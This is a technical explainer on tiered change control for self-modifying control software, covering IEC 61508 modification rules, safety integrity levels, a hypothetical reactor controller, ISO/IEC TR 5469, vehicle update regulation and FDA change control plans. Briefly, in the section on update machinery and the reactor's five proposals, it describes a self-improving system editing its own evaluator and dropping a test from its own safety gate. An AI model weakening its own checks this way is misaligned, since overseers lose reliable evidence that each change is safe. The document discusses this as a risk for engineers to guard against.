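# Tiered change control for self-modifying control software: when to require formal proof and when safety tests are enough

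## What is self-modifying control software, and what is there to decide about its changes?

Self-modifying control software runs a physical process and can change its own parameters, learned policy or code after deployment. With ordinary control software, an engineer edits the program, a colleague reviews the edit, and the plant restarts on the new version. Self-modifying software produces new versions itself, and in some designs installs them too. It may do this every few days.

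Functional safety, the engineering of automatic protection against hazards, developed around the slower arrangement. The International Electrotechnical Commission first published its general standard, IEC 61508, in 1998 and last revised it in 2010. *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026) recounts how engineers of the 1980s, used to hardwired relays, distrusted programmable controllers partly because software was so easy to change, and a change could introduce a fault that stayed hidden for a long time. Engineers came to accept programmable controllers, but with extensive procedures for every change. Those procedures assume that changes are rare and that a person can review each one.

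When control software writes its own changes, someone has to decide in advance what evidence each change needs before it goes live. That evidence might be a mathematical proof, a set of tests with a pass mark, or a new assessment by human engineers. Requiring the strongest evidence for every change could make the software adapt too slowly to be useful, while relying on a weak check for every change could let a dangerous one through. The choice depends on the kind of change, which function it can affect, how much safety depends on that function, and what other protections surround the controller.

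### Five things the software may change

The mildest form of self-modification is changing a parameter, a single number that moves within a range its designers declared beforehand. Insulin pumps already do something close to this. The FDA, the US medical-device regulator, says the software of one such pump, the Omnipod 5, predicts glucose levels and then raises, lowers or pauses insulin delivery by itself. The software works from a baseline rate that it recalculates from the patient's total daily insulin. It does this at every change of the disposable pod, according to a comparison by ADCES (2026), a diabetes educators' association; a rival pump, the MiniMed 780G, updates its equivalent every midnight. Omnipod states that delivery can rise to four times the baseline. Because this ceiling moves with the baseline, a reviewer would still want to know how far the baseline can move.

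The pump adjusts one number every few days without anyone's approval, but it does not change its own algorithm. Algorithm changes come from the manufacturer, Insulet, and must go through a regulator. Insulet obtained FDA clearance to add a target glucose of 100 mg/dL and announced it in December 2025, according to Patient Care Online's *FDA Clears Omnipod 5 Algorithm Updates*.

A learned policy is a controller, usually a neural network, that has been trained, rather than programmed with hand-written rules, to map current sensor readings to the next command. At Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, Yokogawa (2025) put several such policies in direct control of acid gas removal, which uses an amine solvent to strip carbon dioxide and hydrogen sulphide from raw gas. The company trained the policies on a simulator, introduced them in three phases, and reports initial savings of 10% to 15%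 in amine and steam. The plant kept its own safety and interlock functions intact, according to Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco’s Fadhili gas plant*. Yokogawa's announcement does not mention any further learning in service, so Fadhili is an example of a learned policy running a hazardous unit, but not of how such a policy should change while in service.

On-site relearning has reached the pilot stage. According to The Robot Report's *AgiBot deploys its Real-World Reinforcement Learning system* (2025), the robot maker AgiBot claims to have robots learning by reinforcement, or scored trial and error, on an active production line at Longcheer Technology. AgiBot's *Learning while Deploying* describes a broader version that improves one general policy using the experience of a whole fleet, including failures and human interventions. Chemical producers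 are moving more slowly. Evonik Oxeno has AI models in live use at Marl and Antwerp, but they only recommend operating conditions, which operators review before adjusting anything. Automatic transfer to the control system is still in development, according to Chemical Processing's *Evonik Applies AI Models to Live C4 Plant Operations*.

Software that rewrites its own control code is still a research topic. *Toward architecting self-coding information systems* (Falcão, Elberzhager and Vaidhyanathan, 2026) defines a class of systems that generate source code for at least one of their own subsystems and use it at runtime, and proposes it as a new topic for study. In its modest working example, a program that met data in an unknown format had a language model write a converter, then compiled, deployed, tested and used the converter while running. The paper calls reliability the "missing last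 step", and it covers information systems, where a wrong converter garbles data rather than overheating a vessel. For robots, *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reviews systems in which language models write reward code or recovery routines, some of them only in simulation. It also notes that restoring an earlier version of the software does not repair a damaged object.

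Software could also change a safety function, which brings equipment to a safe state or keeps it there with respect to a named hazard, such as an emergency shutdown on high pressure. Lundteigen holds that the current edition of IEC 61508, from 2010, does not permit artificial intelligence in safety functions at all. Her reasons include that training data give only an implicit specification and that nobody can review a trained system as they would review ordinary code. On her reading, a safety function that used AI to rewrite itself in service could not comply with the current edition. A joint ISO and IEC document from 2024 identifies some ways forward.

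The remaining part is the update machinery, the code that proposes, classifies, checks, installs and rolls back changes. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes one round of self-improvement as a loop in which an updater generates candidate changes from experience, an evaluator guides the selection among them, and the system commits the selected one to its next state. While the evaluator stays fixed, the 150th change must meet the same standard as the first. If the software may edit the evaluator too, a blind spot there can reinforce itself from round to round, and passing the evaluation no longer has a fixed meaning. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026), on software agents, likewise separates what an agent may change from how a change is accepted, and recommends that creating a capability should never confer authority. Update machinery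 that improves itself is still at the research stage, even for robots. Luo and colleagues found systems that change the improver's knowledge or tools, but no physical study that isolates the gain from the improver improving itself.

### Safety integrity levels

Some safety functions prevent a minor spill and others prevent many deaths, so IEC 61508 grades each function by how dependable it must be, using four safety integrity levels (SIL 1 to SIL 4). Engineers choose the level by comparing the risk without the function to the risk that society, the regulator or the company will accept. Lundteigen insists that the level belongs to a particular function, not to the system that carries it out, so "SIL 2 software" is at best shorthand.

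Each grade has a numerical band on two scales. A function in low-demand mode sits idle until it is needed, which happens less than once a year on average, so it is measured by the probability that it fails when needed. In high-demand mode, the function is needed once a year or more. In continuous mode, it works all the time as part of normal running, as in much railway signalling. High-demand and continuous functions are both measured by their rate of dangerous failures per hour.

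| SIL | Low demand: probability of failure on demand | Meaning in demands | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour | Meaning in years of operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | one failure in 10 to 100 | 0.000001 to 0.00001 | one failure in about 11 to 114 |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | one failure in 100 to 1,000 | 0.0000001 to 0.000001 | one failure in about 114 to 1,140 |
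| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | one failure in 1,000 to 10,000 | 0.00000001 to 0.0000001 | one failure in about 1,140 to 11,400 |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | one failure in 10,000 to 100,000 | 0.000000001 to 0.00000001 | one failure in about 11,400 to 114,000 |

The figures in years assume 8,760 hours in a year. They are averages over many identical functions, not predictions of how long a given unit will last. One failure in 1,140 years means that if 1,140 such functions ran for a year, we should expect about one to fail dangerously.

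Lundteigen works through a function with a failure probability of 0.005, inside the SIL 2 band. It may fail once in 200 demands. If the process makes one demand a year, the dangerous event gets past the function once in 200 years on average, because

hazard rate = demand rate × probability of failure on demand.

This product matters for self-modifying controllers. The ordinary controller of a plant is usually not a safety function, but its malfunctions are among the things that create demands. Suppose a poor update raises the demands from one a year to four. The product now gives a dangerous event every 50 years, although nobody has touched the safety function. (At four demands a year the function has also moved onto the per-hour scale, so the figure is only a rough guide.)

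### Random and systematic failure

The SIL numbers describe random hardware failures much better than systematic ones. Random hardware failures, such as a stuck valve or a burnt-out transmitter, come from wear and chance. Given enough similar valves, engineers can count the failures and estimate a rate to use in calculations. A systematic failure follows deterministically from a fault in specification, design or code. Software does not wear out, so its failures are all systematic. Given the same inputs and internal state, a faulty line of code fails every time, and a second computer running the same program fails along with the first.

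Lundteigen notes that the calculated figures leave out some types of failure. A SIL therefore also sets how rigorous the design methods, tools and reviews must be, to keep the effect of systematic faults negligible. Each change that software makes to itself can introduce a new systematic fault, which records of wear cannot predict. Even a long record of trouble-free service is limited evidence, because a software upgrade can invalidate field data from the previous version.

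### Change control

Change control, or management of change, is the practice of deciding whether a proposed change may go ahead and recording why. It relies on an impact analysis, a documented study of which functions, modules and evidence the change affects. In Lundteigen's account, the team first looks for any reason not to make the change. If it finds none, it decides how to handle the modification, which often means returning to an earlier phase of the safety work. The size of the edit is a poor guide to how far back the team must go. A new setpoint changes only one number, but the team may have to return to the original hazard and risk assessment. The team must then incorporate its conclusions into the safety case, the structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a given use.

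### One property, proved and tested

A formal proof is a mathematical or machine-checked argument that a model or program meets a stated property in every case the model covers. Suppose a controller opens a coolant valve, and its command must always lie between 0 and 100 per cent. The code computes a raw value *x* from the temperature and then issues *u* = min(100, max(0, *x*)). For any real number *x*, max(0, *x*) is at least 0, so the smaller of that value and 100 lies between 0 and 100. This proves, without any experiment, that *u* stays in range for every temperature and every setting of the controller. The proof assumes that *x* is a real number, so it does not cover the special value "not a number" unless someone adds that case. A failed sensor calculation can produce this value, and the minimum and maximum functions of some programming languages return it unchanged.

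An empirical safety gate accepts or rejects a change based on tests, simulation, trial operation or a trained classifier. A gate for the same property might feed the program 10,000 randomly drawn temperature readings and accept it if every command falls in range. Because the gate runs the actual program, it could catch the "not a number" fault if the tests include such a reading, but it can miss faults that occur only in untested cases. Suppose the sensor has 65,536 possible readings and a rewritten program goes wrong at exactly one of them. Ten thousand independent draws will miss that reading about 86% of the time, so the gate's false acceptance rate, the probability that it accepts an unsafe change, is about 0.86 for this fault. Testing all 65,536 readings would be feasible here and would amount to a proof. But two such sensors give 4.3 billion combinations, and a controller that remembers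 past readings has far more.

Neither check covers whether the valve opens far enough to keep the vessel cool. Somebody has to state that property separately before anyone can prove it or test for it.

### The reactor

One example is a controller for a chemical reactor whose contents give off heat as they react. The controller holds temperature and pressure by adjusting the feed and the coolant, and it proposes about 200 changes a year to its own control code, or about one every 44 hours. The reactor also has a separate high-pressure trip, a SIL 2 function in low-demand mode. A transmitter measures the pressure, a safety controller compares the reading with a limit, and a valve shuts off the feed when the reading exceeds the limit. The requirement for such a trip can be very short. Lundteigen's sample requirement is "The software shall trip the reactor on high pressure", and the detailed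 design then names the transmitter, the input channel and the valve.

The reactor is hypothetical and runs ahead of practice, but the mismatch of pace that it brings out is easy to calculate. Lundteigen gives five years as a typical interval between the periodic independent assessments of a plant's safety systems. In five years this controller would put forward 1,000 changes. The operator therefore wants change tiers, that is, categories of change with a fixed set of evidence and approvals required before installation. Five proposals from one year show what the tiers must cope with:

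- The gain, the factor by which the controller multiplies the temperature error, goes from 1.2 to 1.3. Engineers analysed the range from 0.8 to 1.6 at commissioning and declared it acceptable.
- A rewritten control law replaces the formula that turns temperature and pressure into valve commands.
- A filter that smooths a noisy pressure signal gets a longer time constant, and the trip takes its reading from the same smoothed signal.
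- The trip logic changes, so that the trip waits for two successive high readings before it acts.
- The gate's own test suite loses a slow simulation that has rejected nothing for months.

None of the five changes retrains a learned policy, because this controller modifies code. The gain change looks safest, but the analysis behind its range describes the plant at commissioning, and Luo and colleagues list hardware wear and calibration drift among the conditions that change while a physical system learns. The new control law doesn't modify the trip, but it could affect how often the process triggers it.

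The filter is a few lines of ordinary control code, but changing it can delay the trip. A simple smoothing filter lags behind a steadily rising signal by its time constant. If the pressure climbs at 0.2 bar a second and the time constant goes from 1 second to 10, the trip acts about 9 seconds later, at a true pressure 1.8 bar higher, even though its own program has not changed. Lundteigen reproduces a checklist for independent assessors that includes an item on whether the hardware and software design segregates safety functions from the rest. In this reactor the shared signal breaks that segregation, and only an impact analysis that follows the signal from the transmitter onwards would find the connection.

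The change to the trip logic plainly affects safety. The motive may be good, since requiring two readings reduces false alarms, but it also delays every genuine one. Dropping the slow simulation has no immediate effect on the reactor, but it weakens the testing of every later proposal, including the next filter.

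## What does IEC 61508 require when safety software is changed?

Part 3 of IEC 61508, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), covers software. Clause 7.8 deals with modification, and Table A.8 lists techniques for it. Both apply to software that carries out a safety function, which in the reactor example is the program inside the high-pressure trip. The self-modifying controller falls outside clause 7.8 only if it is properly separate from the trip, and the pressure filter they share puts that in doubt.

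### One change, step by step

Before anyone edits the program to make the trip wait for two successive high readings, the plant needs a written modification procedure, and someone must authorise a request for this particular change. CASS (2016), a scheme for assessing conformity with IEC 61508, publishes a template that turns the clauses of Part 3 into points for an assessor to check. Under this template, the request must state the hazards the change may affect, the extent of the change and the reason for it. Here the hazard is overpressure, the change covers a few lines of logic, and the reason is to reduce false alarms.

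Next, the analyst performs an impact analysis, which identifies the code that will change, the documents that describe it and the phases of the software lifecycle that the change affects. The lifecycle is the sequence of requirements, design, coding and testing that the team followed to produce the original program. If a modification affects functional safety, the team must return to an appropriate phase and work forward from there.

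Suppose the trip reads the pressure once a second. Waiting for a second high reading delays the trip by up to one second, so if the pressure is climbing at 0.2 bar a second, it can be up to 0.2 bar higher when the trip acts. Response time is part of the safety requirements, so in addition to editing and testing the code, the team must reopen the requirements and compare the new delay with the process safety time, which is the time from a failure in the plant or its controller to the hazardous event if the safety function does nothing.

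The modification plan lists the people who will carry out, approve and validate the change, along with their competence. It also specifies the change in detail and sets how much testing will follow. After the edit, engineers re-verify the changed module by checking it against its design. They do the same for other modules the change affects, such as one that reports the state of the trip to the operators. Then they validate the finished software against the safety requirements, either for the complete system or through regression tests, which repeat earlier tests to find out whether anything has stopped working.

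Each step is recorded, so an assessor should be able to trace every modification in the installed program back to its request, impact analysis, approval and test results. The plant must also be able to rebuild earlier versions and to check, during loading, that the new version has completely replaced the old one.

This process takes a lot of work even when people do it. *Practitioners' Perspectives on Change Impact Analysis for Safety-Critical Software* (2016) describes a maker of industrial control systems with SIL 2 certification, hundreds of engineers and more than a million lines of code. Its engineers analyse every source-code change before making it, and the collected analyses are a crucial part of the safety case presented to an external assessor. *Advancing Trace Recovery Evaluation* (2016) reproduces the analysis template of a SIL 2 manufacturer. To answer six of its 13 questions,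 engineers must list trace links, the connections between a changed item and the requirements, tests or documents that depend on it. A program could list the modified files instantly, but it could list only the trace links that somebody has recorded, and those may not show that the trip takes its pressure reading through the controller's filter.

### The modification table

Table A.8 grades these activities by SIL. HR means "highly recommended", R means "recommended", and a dash means no recommendation for or against.

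| Technique in Table A.8 | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Impact analysis | HR | HR | HR | HR |
| 2. Re-verify the changed module | HR | HR | HR | HR |
| 3. Re-verify affected modules | R | HR | HR | HR |
| 4a. Revalidate the complete system | – | R | HR | HR |
| 4b. Regression validation | R | HR | HR | HR |
| 5. Software configuration management | HR | HR | HR | HR |
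| 6. Data recording and analysis | HR | HR | HR | HR |
| 7. Forward traceability, from safety requirements to modification plan | R | R | HR | HR |
| 8. Backward traceability, from modification plan to safety requirements | R | R | HR | HR |

Letters after a number mark alternatives, so a team may choose between 4a and 4b if it can justify the choice. For the SIL 2 trip, regression validation has the stronger recommendation.

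Other tables in the standard also use NR, "not recommended". The 61508 Association's *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010* (2015), a guide to the CASS template, explains that, for the independence of reviewers, anyone who departs from an HR entry or adopts an NR entry should give reasons. The same applies to the technique tables, except that the assessor must also agree with the reasons. Annex A, which holds the tables, is normative, so it counts towards compliance. It requires developers to choose techniques and justify their choice, but it does not make every HR entry mandatory or prohibit every NR entry.

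The table also does not distinguish between kinds of change. A new setpoint and a new algorithm in the same SIL 2 function start with the same grades, and whoever does the impact analysis has to decide how much the difference between them matters. A human team can do this case by case, but for a controller that proposes a change every 44 hours, somebody has to write those distinctions down in advance.

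### Levels of rigour

Two teams can both claim to have re-verified a module when one has tried a few inputs and the other has proved a theorem. Annex C of Part 3 therefore adds an informal scale, which the 61508 Association reproduces:

- R1 has no objective acceptance criteria, or only limited ones. Black-box testing that relies on the tester's judgement is an example.
- R2 has objective criteria that can give high confidence, such as a measured level of test coverage.
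- R3 relies on systematic reasoning that the required property holds, as in a formal proof.

These labels are unrelated to the R for "recommended". The suggested minimum is R1 at SIL 1 and SIL 2, R2 where available at SIL 3, and the highest available rigour at SIL 4. Annex C is informative, meaning that it is guidance rather than a requirement. It also warns that improving one good property can weaken another, as when defensive programming makes code less simple.

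By this scale alone, a change to the SIL 2 trip could be approved using only tests and an engineer's judgement. The CASS template is more specific about testing individual modules. At every SIL, tests must enter the code at every entry point. From SIL 2 they must also execute every statement, and from SIL 3 they must take every branch. SIL 4 adds modified condition/decision coverage, which requires tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

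The two-reading rule shows how these grades differ in the faults they catch. The new code should close the feed valve only if both readings are high, but suppose it contains "or" instead of "and". A test with both readings high executes the statement that closes the valve, and a test with both readings low takes the other branch and leaves it open. Both tests pass despite the error. Modified condition/decision coverage also requires a test with only the first reading high and another with only the second high, and either would expose the fault. This fault causes false alarms rather than missed trips, but tests that meet only the weaker grades can miss dangerous faults too.

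Some of this checking is already automatic. Lundteigen describes the safety manual for ABB's AC 800M controller, whose engineering tools apply programming rules that depend on the SIL. For example, the rules forbid loops in structured-text code for safety applications. If a program breaks a rule, the tools either require an acknowledgement or block the download. Automatic checks like these could handle 200 changes a year as easily as two, but they enforce a coding style, so a program that obeys every rule can still close the valve too late.

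### Does SIL 4 make proof compulsory?

Many people believe that it does. Part 3 mentions formal methods in several tables, with these grades:

| Stage and table | Technique | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements (A.1) | Formal methods | – | R | R | HR |
| Architecture (A.2) | Formal design and refinement | – | R | R | HR |
| Detailed design (A.4) | Formal design and refinement | – | R | R | HR |
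| Module testing (A.5) | Formal verification | – | – | R | R |
| Verification (A.9) | Formal proof | – | R | R | HR |

No formal technique is compulsory, even at SIL 4. The requirements and design tables list formal techniques as lettered alternatives to semi-formal ones, such as state diagrams, which are also highly recommended at that level. Formal proof has its own row in Table A.9, so a SIL 4 team that omits it must justify the omission to the assessor. This is difficult, but an assessor can accept a good argument from other evidence. The recommendation is weaker for hardware. In a table that Lundteigen adapts from Part 2, formal methods are only "recommended" from SIL 2 to SIL 4, and they are one of several options from which developers must choose at least one.

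The belief may come partly from how assessors work. At SIL 4, the CASS template requires evidence that developers used a formal method to *specify* the safety function. This is stricter than the standard's own table, but it does not require proof that the code meets the specification. The accompanying guide also allows alternative methods that meet the spirit of the standard, and it states that its coverage of SIL 4 is incomplete.

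Under the template, a team may omit module tests that it can show are equivalent to its proofs. If engineers prove that the trip code issues a close command whenever two successive readings exceed the limit, they can drop the tests of that logic. They must still measure how long the safety controller takes to run the code, because performance tests remain mandatory. Replacing tests with proofs could save more work for self-modifying software than for a human team, because the software could rerun a machine-checked proof after each of its 200 changes a year instead of repeating the tests, provided the property being proved stays the same.

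### Software that reconfigures or repairs itself

In Table A.2, on software architecture, the entries closest to self-modification are dynamic reconfiguration and "artificial intelligence – fault correction". The 2010 edition makes no recommendation on either at SIL 1 and grades both NR (not recommended) at SIL 2, SIL 3 and SIL 4.

Dynamic reconfiguration originally meant moving functions from failed hardware to working hardware while the system ran, and AI fault correction meant using AI to help a system respond to its own faults. The two rows were not written with today's systems in mind, and a controller that rewrites a working control law to save energy does neither of these things. It still raises the concern behind the grades, which is that the running system is no longer the one that engineers verified.

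Lundteigen's statement that the edition does not permit AI is stronger than these grades, since an NR entry leaves room for a justified exception. She bases her view on a different table, C.2, which lists desirable properties such as a correct specification, simplicity and predictable behaviour. Trained systems do badly on all of these, but Table C.2 belongs to Annex C, which is informative. Her conclusion is probably a good forecast of what an assessor would accept at SIL 2 or above, but it is too strong as an account of the wording, since Table A.2 has no grade against AI at SIL 1.

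### Keeping control and safety apart

The amount of work clause 7.8 requires depends largely on how much of the software counts as safety-related. Under Part 3, as the CASS template sets it out, if software combines safety functions with ordinary ones, all of it counts as safety-related unless the design ensures that failures in the ordinary functions cannot harm the safety functions. If it combines functions of different SILs, all of it takes the highest SIL unless the developers can show that the functions are independent. The evidence for separation must cover shared resources such as memory, processor time, and inputs and outputs.

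IEC 61511, the process industry's own standard, applies the same idea to whole installations. It calls equipment like the reactor's trip a "safety instrumented system", which Wolters Kluwer (2017) describes as a separate and independent combination of sensors, logic solvers and final elements such as valves. By that description, a trip that reads pressure through the controller's filter is not separate. The plant can either treat the filter as part of the SIL 2 function and put every change to it through clause 7.8, or give the trip its own transmitter and signal path. If the trip program also ran on the controller's processor without proven separation, all 200 changes a year would become safety modifications, and a second transmitter is likely to be much cheaper than that.

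Separation takes the controller's code out of clause 7.8, but a bad update can still raise the demand rate on the trip.

### The classes in ISO/IEC TR 5469

The joint ISO and IEC document from 2024 that Lundteigen mentions is a technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469. Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reproduces it without changes. The report sorts AI technology into three classes:

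- Class I is technology that developers can build and review under existing functional-safety standards.
- Class II cannot fully meet those standards, but developers can identify extra requirements and methods that make up the difference.
- Class III is technology for which no such methods were known when the report came out.

One component can span several classes. In a neural network, the ordinary C++ libraries may be Class I while the trained model is Class II or III. The report puts a warehouse robot's camera-based protective stop in Class II because its developers could find methods to address each property it needed, including robustness to image changes. However, Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, regards it as an open question how to verify and validate machine-learning subsystems in safety-critical applications.

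A separate scale describes what the AI is used for. The report offers the scheme as an example, and it includes a restriction that bears directly on self-modification:

| Usage level | Role of the AI technology | Learning in service |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety-related system, able to make automatic decisions | No |
| A2 | Part of the safety-related system, without automatic decisions, as in some diagnostics | No |
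| B1, B2 | Used only while developing the safety-related system | No |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | No |
| D | Outside the safety function, with no effect on it because of segregation and control of behaviour | Possible |

The example given for level C is an AI technique that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system, as the reactor controller does. If the controller's code-writing component counts as AI, then even with a separate transmitter the controller is at level C, where the scheme allows only offline learning, during development. To reach level D, the operator would have to show that something keeps the controller's behaviour within bounds, so that a bad update could not affect the trip even indirectly.

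What counts as offline is debatable. In its comments on dynamic reconfiguration, TR 5469 distinguishes a robot that adjusts its own weights as it learns from regular updates made through a managed process. A controller that drafts a new control law, freezes it and submits it for release looks more like the managed process, while one that installs its draft directly looks more like the learning robot. Direct installation calls for caution because, according to the report, continuous improvement undermines earlier verification as it moves a function away from the behaviour that engineers tested.

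### The coming revisions

TR 5469 notes that the entries for AI fault correction and dynamic reconfiguration are under review for future editions of Part 3. The British standards body BSI issued a draft of the third edition of Part 3, *BS EN IEC 61508-3 Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), on 21 February 2025. A European catalogue entry for the same draft, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), shows that the enquiry stage ended on 16 May 2025. It lists a publication date of 14 September 2026 but still marks the document "not published", so that date appears to be planned. In July 2026 Lundteigen still treated the 2010 edition as current. An operator should check the status of each part before relying on it, and cannot claim compliance based on a draft.

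The classes in TR 5469 are not binding either, because a technical report is only informative. Lundteigen reports that ISO and IEC are already developing TR 5469 into a formal standard. The follow-on project is ISO/IEC TS 22440, a technical specification, which can contain requirements, unlike a technical report.

### Where automated updates break the assumptions

Clause 7.8 starts with a request and was written for human requesters. Software can fill in the form. The reactor controller could state that a new control law will cut coolant use by 2%, list the files it changes and name the hazards the change is likely to affect. But the request is meant to make someone consider whether the change is worth its risk, and here the controller would be describing the risk of its own proposal. The CASS template also requires the plan to name the staff who implement, approve and validate a modification.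 If approval is automatic, the closest equivalent to a named approver is the person who approved the rules for it.

TR 5469 offers a partial workaround. It extends the impact-analysis row of Table A.8 so that planners consider foreseeable triggers for change during development, including planned continuous changes. They can then write a model change protocol that sets out what to do in each case. People would judge a set of future changes once, and the software would have to stay within that set. Changing the gain within its analysed range fits this arrangement well. A newly written control law fits only if the protocol can describe in advance what makes such a law acceptable.

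An impact analysis also needs a baseline, a stable version against which to compare the change. If analysing and revalidating one change takes two weeks, the controller will produce seven or eight more proposals in that time. Engineers must either leave these waiting or analyse several against the same baseline and risk missing their combined effect. Suppose the vessel can tolerate an extra pressure rise of 1.9 bar before the trip acts. The longer filter time constant adds 1.8 bar, and the two-reading rule adds up to 0.2 bar. Each change passes when compared with the baseline, but together they can exceed the margin by 0.1 bar. The baseline also includes the tools. Under the CASS template, even a change in a compiler's optimisation settings counts as a significant software modification, and each new version of a development tool needs its own qualification. Update machinery that generates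 code acts as a development tool, so when it rewrites itself, its earlier approvals no longer apply, just as an upgrade can invalidate proven-in-use data.

Independent assessment also takes time. According to Lundteigen, a functional safety assessment takes one or two people a few days to prepare, followed by a visit of one or two days, and even then the assessors only spot-check the main documents. They can examine the procedure by which the reactor controller changes itself and a sample of the results, but they cannot assess each version before the next proposal arrives.

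## How do vehicle, medical, machinery and aviation rules treat frequent or automatic updates?

Carmakers, medical-device firms, machine builders and aircraft manufacturers also change safety-related software in products they have already sold. Their regulators have had to decide which changes require renewed approval, whether changes can be approved before they are written, and whether a product may change itself in service without a person releasing the change. Most of these rules do not apply to a chemical reactor, but they show which arrangements regulators have accepted for frequent changes, and under what conditions.

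### Road vehicles

Two sets of rules apply to a car's software updates. ISO 26262, an adaptation of IEC 61508 for road vehicles, covers the engineering, and UN Regulation 156 covers the update process and the vehicle's legal approval.

ISO 26262 grades safety requirements by automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D, with D the most demanding. Its change-management clause, in Part 8, resembles clause 7.8 of IEC 61508. Every change request needs an identifier, a reason and an exact description. Engineers work out which documents and components the change affects and what it could do to functional safety, and authorised people then accept, reject or postpone it. The standard has separate rules for calibration data, the numbers that tune a program to a particular vehicle. Engineers must specify which values are valid, so they can verify a range once and choose a value inside it later.

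Regulation 156 builds on type approval, in which an authority examines one design and the manufacturer may then sell any number of vehicles that match it. After a software update, vehicles already on the road may no longer match the approved design. The software company itemis notes that the regulation covers updates installed by cable in a workshop as well as those sent over the air.

The authority approves the vehicle type and certifies the manufacturer's process for updates, called a software update management system, but it does not certify each update. According to *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, a page from the UK's approval authority, the Vehicle Certification Agency, assessors audit this system and interview the people involved, which is very different from a conventional vehicle regulation. The certificate lasts at most three years before the manufacturer must have it extended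 (Intecs Solutions, 2021). In the EU, new whole-vehicle approvals for ordinary production cars have had to meet the regulation since July 2024.

The manufacturer then judges each update for itself. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) requires a procedure for deciding whether an update makes entries in the approval file out of date, whether the old test results still cover the vehicle, and whether any changed function affects the type approval. If a carmaker wants automatic emergency braking to react earlier to cyclists, for example, it has to decide whether the braking tests in the approval file, which used the old software, still cover the car. If they don't, it must go back to the authority. If an update only adds a feature to the music player, the manufacturer can record its reasoning and release the update.

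For every update, the manufacturer must record the purpose, the systems that the update may affect, which of those have type approval, and whether it sought a new approval. It must also confirm that the update passed verification and validation. These requirements assume that someone prepares and releases each update. The regulation does not explicitly prohibit a car that rewrites its own braking code overnight, but it has no procedure for one, and the manufacturer could not complete the record for a change it had not seen.

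ISO 24089, a 2023 standard on software update engineering, covers the practical side of updates: the organisation, the update project, the servers, the vehicle, the update package and the campaign (the rollout of a package to a chosen set of vehicles). It helps a manufacturer install the right package in the right car while the car is in a safe state, and deal with failed installations. ISO 26262 and the technical regulation on braking still cover the safety of a new braking algorithm itself.

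### From a certified process to a safe update

A manufacturer can have a certified update process and still release an unsafe update, so it matters how far the rules close that gap.

Automotive engineering already has rough tiers for updates. *The Rise of the Software-Defined Vehicle* (Liotou, Tzelalidou and Christodoulou, 2026), a survey of cars whose functions depend mainly on software, distinguishes firmware updates from application updates. Firmware updates can affect braking and steering, so they need extensive validation. Application updates, such as those to navigation or entertainment, need less rigorous testing and reach drivers sooner. In both cases, the manufacturer checks that the new module is compatible with the hardware and the other modules, tests its behaviour in a simulator or similar environment, and restores the old version if installation fails.

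This distinction is easy to apply, but it sorts updates by where the code sits rather than by what it can affect. The reactor's pressure filter is ordinary control code, yet it can delay the trip. In a car, an entertainment application that took too much processor time could similarly delay a safety function if the two shared a computer without proper separation. The impact analysis in ISO 26262 should catch this if the engineers trace the shared resource.

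Regulation 156 also requires the manufacturer to confirm that an update passed validation, but it does not specify how strong the evidence must be or require stronger evidence for a higher ASIL. In *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems*, Andreasyan, Struve and colleagues (2026) explain that engineers have to redo validation, regression checks, compiler qualification and the evidence itself after each over-the-air cycle. They include a separate term for this recurring work in their model of certification cost, but have no measurements to put into it. In *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles*, Marko, Möhlmann and colleagues (2020) argued for some form of re-certification, because fixing one error can disturb functions that engineers have already proven.

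Some legal questions are also unresolved. Zastrow (2021), of the carmaker Stellantis, asked governments to harmonise their national laws so that manufacturers could send updates that affect a vehicle's approval to cars already on the road. More than four years later, a numbering system for approvals that change through software was still only a proposal in an action plan listed by GlobalAutoRegs, a service that tracks vehicle rules (*UN R156*, 2025). According to GlobalAutoRegs, it was still under discussion in May 2026.

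The rules cover updates but leave a gap. An authority can check that a manufacturer asks the right questions about every update, but it still relies on the manufacturer to answer them correctly. The approval paperwork was also designed for cars that don't change after they are sold.

### Medical devices: approving a plan of changes

US law lets the FDA approve changes to a medical device before the manufacturer makes them. A manufacturer normally needs a new submission to the FDA for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. However, section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act allows the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without another submission, as long as it follows the plan exactly.

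The section applies to every type of device, but the most developed guidance is for devices that use AI. The FDA first finalised that guidance in December 2024, and the current version is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). The equivalent for all devices, FDA's *Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices* (2024), is a draft. A plan is always optional. The guidance is also not binding, so a manufacturer may propose another approach that satisfies the law.

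An early example is Caption Guidance, which helps medical staff who are not ultrasound specialists capture usable images of the heart. The FDA authorised it in February 2020. In its 2021 action plan for AI in medical software, the agency highlighted the manufacturer's use of a PCCP for future modifications. A poor update might lead to a poor image, but the software only advises the person holding the probe and does not move anything itself.

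In the webinar FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), FDA staff explained that a plan has three parts. The description of modifications lists each planned change and the performance the device must have after it. The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will develop, test and install each change, with acceptance criteria fixed beforehand. For an AI model, this includes how the manufacturer will manage data, retrain the model, evaluate its performance and carry out the update. In the impact assessment, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the protocol reduces the risks. The FDA also recommends a table that links every change to the parts of the protocol that apply to it.

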